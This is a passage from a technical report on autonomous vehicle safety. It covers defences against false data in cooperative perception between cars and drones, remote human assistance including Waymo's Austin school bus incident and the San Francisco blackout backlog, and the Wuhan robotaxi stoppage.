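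The tests used five vehicles from V2X-Sim, another simulated dataset, with one to four attackers. The defence identified every attacker, on average within two to five frames. It wrongly flagged honest vehicles only when two of the five were attackers, at a rate of about 6%. In one test with two attackers, the detection score fell from 80.7% to 17.0%, and the defence raised it to 68.9%. A single car scored 56.4%, so cooperation still improved detection. The method needed an average of 2.5 extra detection runs per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for a similar method called PASAC.

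But the attacks in these tests corrupted the whole scene, which makes them easy to detect. If a frame contains 20 objects and the attacker removes one, the similarity is 19/20, or 0.95, far above the alarm level. Half-metre shifts would probably also pass, because most shifted objects would still count as matches. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves similarity high has not affected perception significantly. That may be true of the average score, but a single missing car is a significant error if a van is about to pull out in front of it.

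The method also assumes that the first frame is correct. A drone that is already compromised when it joins the van could make its false report part of the reference.

### One car and one drone

All of these results come from cars and roadside sensors, so we can only infer how they apply to a van and a drone. The most obvious difference is that when two participants disagree, there is no majority. In the simple trust formula, each conflict between the van and the drone adds one to b for both, so their scores fall equally and can't be used to tell which one is wrong.

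Pseudo-random Bayesian inference does not solve this either. With two participants, each forms a group of its own. If one passes every round and the other never does, G equals N and the estimate is log₂ 2, or one attacker. The paper's appendix proves that the estimate then stays at one. To identify the attacker, the software has to compare each participant's picture with the earlier fused frame, but the van's own picture lacks everything that only the drone could see. If that frame held ten objects and the van can detect three of them by itself, its similarity is 0.3, which is below the alarm level, so the method could flag the honest van.

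The van can settle a disagreement by trusting its own sensors, as CAD does, but then every conflict counts against the drone, including those caused by the van's errors. Conflicts would be common even with an honest drone, since the car and the drone in V2U4Real each located many objects that the other did not. A strict check that treated these conflicts as deliberate false reports would soon exclude an honest drone.

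Position errors make it hard to choose a threshold. PosePert needs a shift of only half a metre, and an honest drone whose heading is off by 0.36° misplaces an object 80 m away by the same amount. The check therefore has to tolerate shifts as large as those an attacker needs, unless the drone can measure its heading much more accurately.

The most serious weakness is that the drone is useful where the van cannot check its reports. When cars shared finished detections, attempts to remove an object succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, because honest cars still reported it. The van has no such protection if only the drone can see the oncoming lane, because no other list contains the object and an attacker can remove it by leaving it out of the drone's list.

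Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider attacks in blind spots hard to detect but usually harmless, because hidden objects tend to be far away or several lanes over. In their example, the nearest false object was more than 20 m from the deceived car. The van, however, can go only if the hidden lane is clear, and an oncoming car matters even at 150 m. Attacks that do little harm among cars in ordinary traffic could therefore be among the most dangerous for a vehicle guided by a drone.

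The van has a better chance of detecting a false report about an object that both it and the drone can see. In the simulated braking tests, which had only two participants, the deceived car and the attacker, PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs. This is the closest measured case to one car and one drone, although both participants were ground vehicles with the same type of lidar. PoseGuard would probably work less well on an object hidden from the van, because the van would have no detection of its own to compare and its features for that spot would contain little or no evidence.

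Zhang, Jin and colleagues also measured how much a car can check by itself. Using only the deceived car's own map, CAD detected 70% to 78% of false additions, compared with 80% to 85% using everyone's maps. For removals, the rates were 24% to 29% and 38% to 43%. These rates include ordinary detection errors as well as attacks. The targets were all within 30 m, so the car could probably see many of them, but its own map would be blank for a lane hidden by a lorry.

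Differences in sensors and detection networks are unlikely to give much protection against false reports. A van and a drone will often differ in both, so an attacker who has studied one may not know the other. But when Zhang, Zhang and Mao developed PosePert on one network and used it against a car with another, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when the networks were the same. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) also studies attacks on mixed groups, in which the receiver translates each participant's features into a common format. Both studies assume that the group consists of ground vehicles or other machines sharing a similar view, so it is unknown how well a false aerial view would survive the translation.

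### What researchers have tested on drones

Most experiments with false data on drones concern the drone's own navigation. In *MIXED-SENSE*, Pant, Lin and colleagues (2024) flew a real drone while feeding it simulated false satellite positions, and used a network of cameras around it to counter the attack. The experiment shows that outside observers can help when a drone's position is wrong, but not whether they could detect a false list of cars sent by a drone whose position is correct.

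An older proposal, *Real-time Framework for Trust Monitoring in a Network of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020), bases each drone's trust score on the observations of a separate audit unit instead of the drones' own reports. The unit checks whether each drone does its assigned tasks and follows its expected path. A compromised drone could pass these checks by flying as planned while omitting a car from its report.

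A drone that nobody has broken into can also send false reports if something in the street deceives its camera or lidar. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists defences for small drones and rates how much computing they need. Training the detector on examples of attacks takes too much computing for many small aircraft, while comparing camera and lidar data takes less. That comparison can reveal that one of the drone's sensors is wrong, but it does not help against an attacker who controls the drone's software and can alter the data from both.

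### Finding a third source

To detect a false report about the hidden lane, the van needs another source that can see the lane. A second drone would help only if an attacker could not take over both at once. Two drones from the same company probably run the same software and take orders from the same server, so a single break-in could make both send the same false report. This would be a common-cause failure, and the drones' agreement would make the report look more reliable than it is.

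After pulling out, when its own sensors have a view of the oncoming lane, the van can also compare what they detect with what the drone reported a few seconds earlier. Over hundreds of passes, these checks would reveal a drone that often misses cars. They would not stop an attacker who sends accurate reports for months and then a single false one, because the van would detect the false report only when it was already in the oncoming lane.

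A simpler precaution is to use the drone's reports only to make the van more cautious. The van would wait if the drone reported a car, but would not pull out just because the drone reported none. A false report of a car could still delay the van, but a report that left out a real car could no longer send it into traffic. This precaution has little drawback on a wide street, where the van can edge out and check with its own sensors. On the narrow street, the van would have to stay behind the lorry, because it had only the drone's report to show that the lane was empty. A roadside camera run by a different organisation could confirm that report, but the drone is less useful on a street that already has such a camera.

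## Remote human help and what happens when requests pile up

A remote worker could also help the van behind the lorry, by looking through its cameras and advising it to wait, edge out or turn round. Like a drone, a worker can give a wrong answer that the vehicle cannot check. A worker may also be busy, because there are far fewer workers than vehicles and a single event can make hundreds of vehicles request help at once. Both problems have occurred on public roads, the first in Austin and the second in San Francisco.

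### From a question to an answer

Seven US companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. One of the letters, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), covers Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo's letter gives the most detail on how a request is handled.

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even if it could proceed confidently without help. Software passes the request to a free agent certified for that type of question. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The agent studies the scene and answers, on average within "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent does. If an answer arrives, the car can follow it, delay acting on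 it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Other companies divide the work differently. A Motional car normally stops or slows to a crawl before it requests help, then sends the agent a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents approve plans that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. If an Aurora truck gets no reply, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

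The work also changes as the software improves. According to Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. The remaining requests are probably harder on average, so fewer requests may not mean proportionally less work.

Tesla and Waymo have tools that allow remote driving or something close to it. Tesla's staff can take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Waymo's tool lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

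Agents also deal with the aftermath of crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the car braked by itself. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The child reported minor injuries.

### What seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that all seven companies declined to disclose how often their vehicles receive human help. Only Waymo had agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo says it trains them on US road rules and keeps the most complex incidents for a team in the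 United States.

The companies were more open about latency. The table gives the one-way delay in milliseconds. A dash means the company gave no figure or Markey's office did not publish one.

| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
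| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office considers the spread a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies reply that agents only give advice and that the vehicle handles anything urgent. Zoox adds in its letter that a robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

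The companies have the better argument about network delay. Suppose an agent takes five seconds to study a scene and answer. With Waymo's figures, the answer reaches the car 5.3 seconds after the car sent the picture if the agent is in the US, and 5.5 seconds if the agent is abroad. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves more than 26 m in either case. The car therefore has to track moving objects itself wherever the agent is, and the agent's advice is useful mainly about things that stay the same for a while, such as a closed lane.

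The delays in the table also leave out the time a request waits for a free agent. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time from the vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it, which would include that wait. Most companies gave transmission times instead. Waymo explicitly distinguished transmission time from the time for the whole process, but for the latter it gave only an average, the "matter of seconds", and no worst case. It replied two months after a backlog in San Francisco left its cars standing at junctions for minutes.

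Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most questions themselves, and says that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. This is a reasonable objection to using the number as a score for autonomy, but the number is still needed to judge whether a company has enough agents. Waymo and May Mobility called the number of requests confidential business information, along with their internal policies and any incidents to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional answered the question about incidents, saying it had had no such crash or near miss.

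An independent audit gives some support to Waymo's description of the work. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its practices followed the AVSC guidance on remote assistance. Waymo's summary of the audit covers training, procedures and cybersecurity, but not how the centres would handle a surge of requests.

### A wrong answer in Austin

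All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case (HWY26FH007) in which a vehicle followed such advice.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It displayed flashing red lights and extended its two stop arms. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, one of them directly behind the Waymo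 car. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asked whether a slow connection might have given the agent an outdated picture, and whether the agent held a US driving licence. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked at one of Waymo's US centres, which have the shorter delay, and a bus loading children looks much the same from one second to the next. The staff with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or why the answer was wrong.

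The companies' distinction between advice and control is accurate here but not very reassuring. The car controlled its own steering and speed throughout, and it formally made the decision to go. But it had stopped because it could not determine one fact, and the agent supplied that fact. A vehicle can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question its sensors could not settle. The van behind the lorry has the same problem with the drone's report of an empty lane.

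Designers could make it harder to release the vehicle than to hold it. One agent's "yes" would keep the car waiting, but after a "no" the car would move only once a second agent agreed or its own cameras showed the arms folding in. A second agent would catch many careless mistakes, but fewer of those caused by a poor picture, because both agents would see the same one. The second check would also double the staff time for each question that needed it.

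The case is one of many involving school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a pupil was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update it said it had finished installing in November, so the 12 January incident happened after the fix. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March 2026.

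On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA says most of the incidents came after the update. It is unclear how many involved a remote agent's answer. If most did not, better software is the main remedy, but it would not fix cases where a car stops properly and an agent then gives it a wrong answer.

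The NTSB's account of the January case is preliminary and gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The timeline below combines PG&E's starting time for the outage, reported by Smart Cities Dive, with two filings to the state regulator. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

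| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's major outage begins; it later affects about 130,000 customers |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote assistance rise far above the usual number |
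| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problem vehicles |

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, a car also waited for an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time they created a backlog of requests, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited.

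On the three-degree scale, the confirmation looks optional, because a Waymo car can cross a dark junction by itself. But the car was instructed to wait for an answer, which made the confirmation essential at that junction. A company could easily miss such a dependence if it looks only at what its software can do and not at when the software waits.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the car in the rest, which SFCTA, the county transport authority, puts at 63. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. Waymo has not published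 how long the stops lasted, and it counts a stop as resolved whether the car drove on after three minutes or 40.

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer told the judge that the number of stops was confidential (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). Waymo published it three weeks later.

The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The SFMTA believes the true numbers were considerably higher, because staff were too busy with more urgent work to report every incident.

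A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymo had a warning six months earlier, on 8 June, when dispatchers made five calls to the line, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

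Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. Waymo's incident manager told a city hearing that the company had let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A car returning to its depot still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, and it might need another confirmation there. This may be why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

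Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* explains that he meant the handling of many vehicles that needed help at the same time. He also called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

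Waymo's account largely supports him. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and Waymo added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals only afterwards. But management and software are hard to separate here, because the software was working as designed when it made every uncertain car wait for a person. More agents would have shortened the wait, and a different software rule would have avoided much of it.

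A poor mobile connection may have added to the delay. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo's filing attributes the slow responses to the number of requests. Either way, this was a common-cause failure, because the same power cut darkened the traffic signals the cars needed, disrupted the networks that carried their requests for help, and overloaded the emergency services that had to move the stranded cars. The jams also raised the question of whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has wanted a stricter definition of that term for years.

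### Why a queue grows so quickly

Waymo's backlog is an example of a problem that telephone companies faced a century ago. The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out how many operators an exchange needed to keep callers from waiting too long, and call centres still use his formula, now known as Erlang C. It starts with the average number of agents who are busy:

a = λ s

Here λ is the number of requests per minute and s is the average time, in minutes, that an agent spends on one. If there are c agents and a is smaller than c, the share of requests that have to wait is

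P = B / (1 − (a/c)(1 − B))

where

B = (aᶜ / c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ / c!)

B is the share of requests that would find every agent busy if no queue could form. The sign "!" means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 4! is 24. The average wait, counting the requests that do not wait at all, is

W = P s / (c − a)

As c − a gets close to zero, the wait increases steeply.

Suppose 70 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can clear 140 requests a minute. The figure of 70 comes from Waymo's letter and is an approximate worldwide number from February 2026. The handling time and request rates are assumptions.

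| Requests per minute | Agents busy on average | Share that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.01 seconds |
| 130 | 65 | 44% | 2.6 seconds |
| 138 | 69 | 86% | 26 seconds |
| 200 | all 70 | practically all | keeps growing |

Almost nobody waits at 100 requests a minute, but at 138 the average wait is nearly as long as the handling time. A manager who watches only the average wait would therefore see little sign of trouble until the agents were almost fully busy.

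At 200 requests a minute the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles. It grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. Agents take 140 requests a minute, so a new request then waits 600/140 minutes, or about 4 minutes and 17 seconds. If the rate drops back to 100 at that point, the agents reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it, which brings the total disruption to 25 minutes.

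These numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not reconstruct the evening of 20 December, and the reported figures do not fit them well. Even if all of the roughly 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour and each had needed one confirmation, the agents would have received about 117 requests a minute, below the example's capacity of 140. Either the agents needed far longer than 30 seconds, or only some of them could take these requests, or other requests and bad connections took up much of their time. Waymo has not published the data that would show which explanation is right. Doubling the number of agents would do little if the limit was the small number with the right certificate.

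Erlang C also assumes that every agent can answer every question. Splitting the 70 agents into two separate groups of 35, each with 50 requests a minute, would raise the share of requests that wait from 0.5% to about 4%. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, which is roughly true when one car meets a fallen branch and another an odd arrangement of cones. It is not true in a blackout, when every car in the district meets the same problem at once.

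The formula also assumes that no request leaves the queue without an answer. On a normal day this makes it too pessimistic, because Waymo's cars resolve most of their own questions while they wait. For instance, a delivery lorry moves off and the car no longer needs advice on how to pass it. But a traffic signal that has lost power stays dark, so a car waiting for confirmation is less likely to resolve the question itself. The blackout may therefore have removed what normally keeps the queue short, just as the number of requests rose.

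The size of the fleet limits how long the queue can get, because a car that is already waiting does not usually send a second request. But if 600 of the 829 cars in the affected area were waiting, the queue would stop growing mainly because most of the fleet was standing still.

### Shortening the queue

A company can hire more agents, shorten the time they spend on each request, or reduce the number of requests. In the example, handling 200 requests a minute at 30 seconds each would take more than 100 agents. The original 70 could just keep up if they spent 20 seconds on each request, but hurrying them could lead to more answers like the one in Austin. Extra agents would have little to do on most days, so a company would need a way to call in trained staff at short notice.

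Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now tell cars that their area has a blackout, so they need fewer confirmations. One message can replace hundreds of identical answers. However, a mistake in that message could affect every car in the area, whereas an agent's wrong answer affects only one. The cars' cameras limit this risk, since a car can still detect a signal that is lit. A car has less protection if it proceeds more readily through a dark junction where an agent would have noticed a police officer directing traffic.

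Zoox limits the demand on its staff earlier. It monitors how busy they are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. Turning away riders loses some revenue but reduces how many vehicles need help at once. It works best at the first sign of a queue, because cars already on the road may still need help to return.

At the city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and described further changes, including more training for emergency line staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when the company would have more capacity. The SFMTA wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the fleet and to test them in exercises with the city. Such an exercise could measure, for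 example, how long agents take to answer when hundreds of cars send the same question over a congested network, which Erlang C can only estimate.

Koopman told Reuters that regulators should go further and require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake could block roads and damage mobile networks as well as knock out traffic lights. If the networks failed completely, the cars could not receive answers from remote agents or messages about the blackout.

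## What a vehicle does when a service disappears

On the evening of 31 March 2026, three months after the power cut in San Francisco, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Police reported no injuries, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

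Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu called customer service repeatedly without getting through. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took almost two hours.

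### An unexplained stoppage

The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause, a term too broad to identify what failed. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed any details by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Baidu still had not done so in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

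Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presents the loss of contact as fact but gives no source.

The passengers' accounts are consistent with Zhu's explanation but do not prove it. Lu's car eventually left the carriageway, so it could evidently still drive. According to FintecDaily, another passenger pressed the emergency button and reached a customer service agent, who blamed a network fault. At least one connection to that car was therefore working. A "network fault" could also mean a broken mobile network, an overloaded server or a wrong instruction sent to many cars. A map error is possible too, because a map fault had already made Apollo Go suspend its service in August 2024.

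The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the more than 100 cars reported to have stopped were about a tenth of the fleet. Perhaps the count is too low, or many cars were off the road that evening. Otherwise, the cars that stopped probably shared something that the rest did not, such as a server or a software version.

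The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says Chinese regulators responded to the stoppage by halting new permits across the industry, so companies could not add robotaxis, start trials or expand to new cities. Three government agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their safety. Reuters could not immediately verify the pause, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

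The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Existing services outside Wuhan had kept running during the review. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that two competitors, Pony.ai and WeRide, had added hundreds of cars by late May, although some may have entered service before the pause.

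Apollo Go returned to Wuhan by early August, mainly on quieter suburban roads. According to FintecDaily, its updated terms of 18 August list network failures, power failures and hacking among the known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. These terms may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but they don't help drivers stuck behind a stopped car.

### Why many cars stop at once

Whatever the cause was, the Wuhan stoppage looks like another common-cause failure, in which one fault stops many cars at once. Reliability figures for single cars can hide this risk almost completely.

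Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis on the road. Each stops because of a fault of its own once every 1,000 hours, and each stop lasts half an hour. On average, half a car is then standing still at any moment. If the faults are independent, the number of stopped cars follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability that unrelated rare events coincide:

P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

Here m is the average number of stopped cars, 0.5, and P(k) is the probability that exactly k cars are stopped. The probability is about 1.3% for three cars and roughly 1 in 10¹⁸⁸ for 100. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of single cars would therefore have ruled out an evening like the one in Wuhan.

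If every car also needs a server that fails during service hours once every 1,000 days, and the cars drive ten hours a day, each car makes one extra stop per 10,000 hours. Its rate rises from 1 to 1.1 stops per 1,000 hours. A regulator comparing averages would hardly notice the difference, but about once every three years the server failure stops all 1,000 cars at the same time.

The disruption also grows faster than the number of cars. Suppose a company has 20 recovery crews and each needs half an hour per car. Clearing 20 cars takes half an hour, 100 cars take two and a half hours, and 1,000 take more than a day. The crews also have to get through the traffic jam the cars have caused. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a company may have to free them in a particular order. He suspects this is difficult if the company's software treats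 each car as independent.

A safeguard that works for one car can fail when a hundred cars need it at once. One passenger in Wuhan said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). If the emergency line also depends on the servers that have failed, passengers can't use it when they need it.

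### Boats without a connection

The satellite internet service Starlink had a global outage in August 2025. The outage cut off about two dozen uncrewed boats that the US Navy was testing off California and left them adrift for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. The cause of the lost connection is known in this case, unlike in Wuhan.

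A service can also become unreliable because too many vehicles use it. In Navy tests with boats and drones in April 2025, Starlink had trouble handling the amount of data needed to control several vehicles. A test with a single boat might not have revealed this. The Navy also criticised radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat in its report, so other equipment on board did not guarantee a good connection.

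Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argues that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. His argument is reasonable for a test in open water, where a drifting boat usually has room around it, but it would be harder to defend for a car on an elevated road. Whether the connection is good enough for a vehicle can depend on where the vehicle ends up when it stops.

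### Is a car in a traffic lane safe enough?

An automated driving system that cannot continue should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but engineers and lawyers disagree about whether stopping in a traffic lane qualifies. The dispute centres on SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a human has to be ready to take over when the system requests it, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

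Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of safety. He argues that a car waiting for remote assistance is level 4 if it continues to move safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it stops in moving traffic where a human driver would have kept going, he thinks it is arguably level 3. This is a serious objection because a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

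The argument for stopping at once is that it may be unclear what has failed. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thinks that an unexpected event probably triggered a safety check in the Wuhan cars, and describes the stop as a deliberate protective measure. If a car's cameras or brakes are faulty, the risk grows the further it drives. Changing lanes to reach the roadside also relies more on the sensors than braking in a straight line does. And a company cannot test every possible fault, so it needs a simple response for those it did not foresee.

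Stopping in a traffic lane transfers risk to other people. If a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, a car that stands in it for 30 minutes forces about 600 drivers to brake or go round it. If the car instead drives 400 m to a lay-by at 5 m/s, it obstructs the lane for 80 seconds, and about 27 vehicles come up behind it. The car should normally leave the lane if its sensors work, but if they can't detect its surroundings, driving for 80 seconds could well be more dangerous than standing still with the hazard lights on.

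The argument for stopping at once is therefore weak when a car has lost only its connection. Zhu told Wang that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car eventually left its lane, so it may have been able to do so at the start. Investigators would need to know which fault its software had detected to judge whether it should have.

China's new mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems may settle part of the question there. According to the commentary on 凤凰网, a June 2026 draft requires the on-board system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The final standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. In Shanghai, rules from October 2026 also require companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. In the example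 above, a 15-minute wait would still affect 300 drivers, and a company would need many staff to reach 100 cars at once by the deadline.

### How far a vehicle must see to stop

Losing a remote view is much less dangerous if the vehicle can stop within the distance that its own sensors cover. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes take effect and a the rate at which the vehicle then slows down. During the time t, the vehicle travels v t at full speed. Braking takes v / a seconds at an average speed of v / 2, which gives the second part. Solving for speed gives the fastest safe speed for a known sight distance:

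v = a (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

If the brakes take effect after t = 0.5 seconds and slow the vehicle at a = 5 m/s², a vehicle that can see 30 m ahead can drive at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h) and still stop within that distance. It travels 7.5 m before the brakes take effect and 22.5 m while braking. The table also gives maximum speeds for other distances and for a slippery road, where the vehicle brakes half as hard.

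| Sight distance | Top speed at 5 m/s² | Top speed at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 28 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 20 m | 43 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 75 m | 90 km/h | 65 km/h |
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 76 km/h |

The formula applies to a stationary obstacle. On a lane too narrow for two vehicles, an oncoming car also needs room to stop. If both vehicles drive and brake alike, each can use only half of the visible distance. A sight distance of 30 m then limits each vehicle to 10 m/s (36 km/h).

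Suppose that hedges limit a car's own view of a winding country road to 30 m, but a drone ahead gives it a clear view of 75 m. The car drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the highest speed at which it can stop within 75 m. If the drone's video stops, the car needs the full 75 m and 5.5 seconds to stop. Its own sensors at first cover only the nearest 30 m, and it takes about two seconds for the car to get close enough for them to cover the whole stopping distance. Until then, the car relies on the drone's last picture for the part its sensors can't yet cover.

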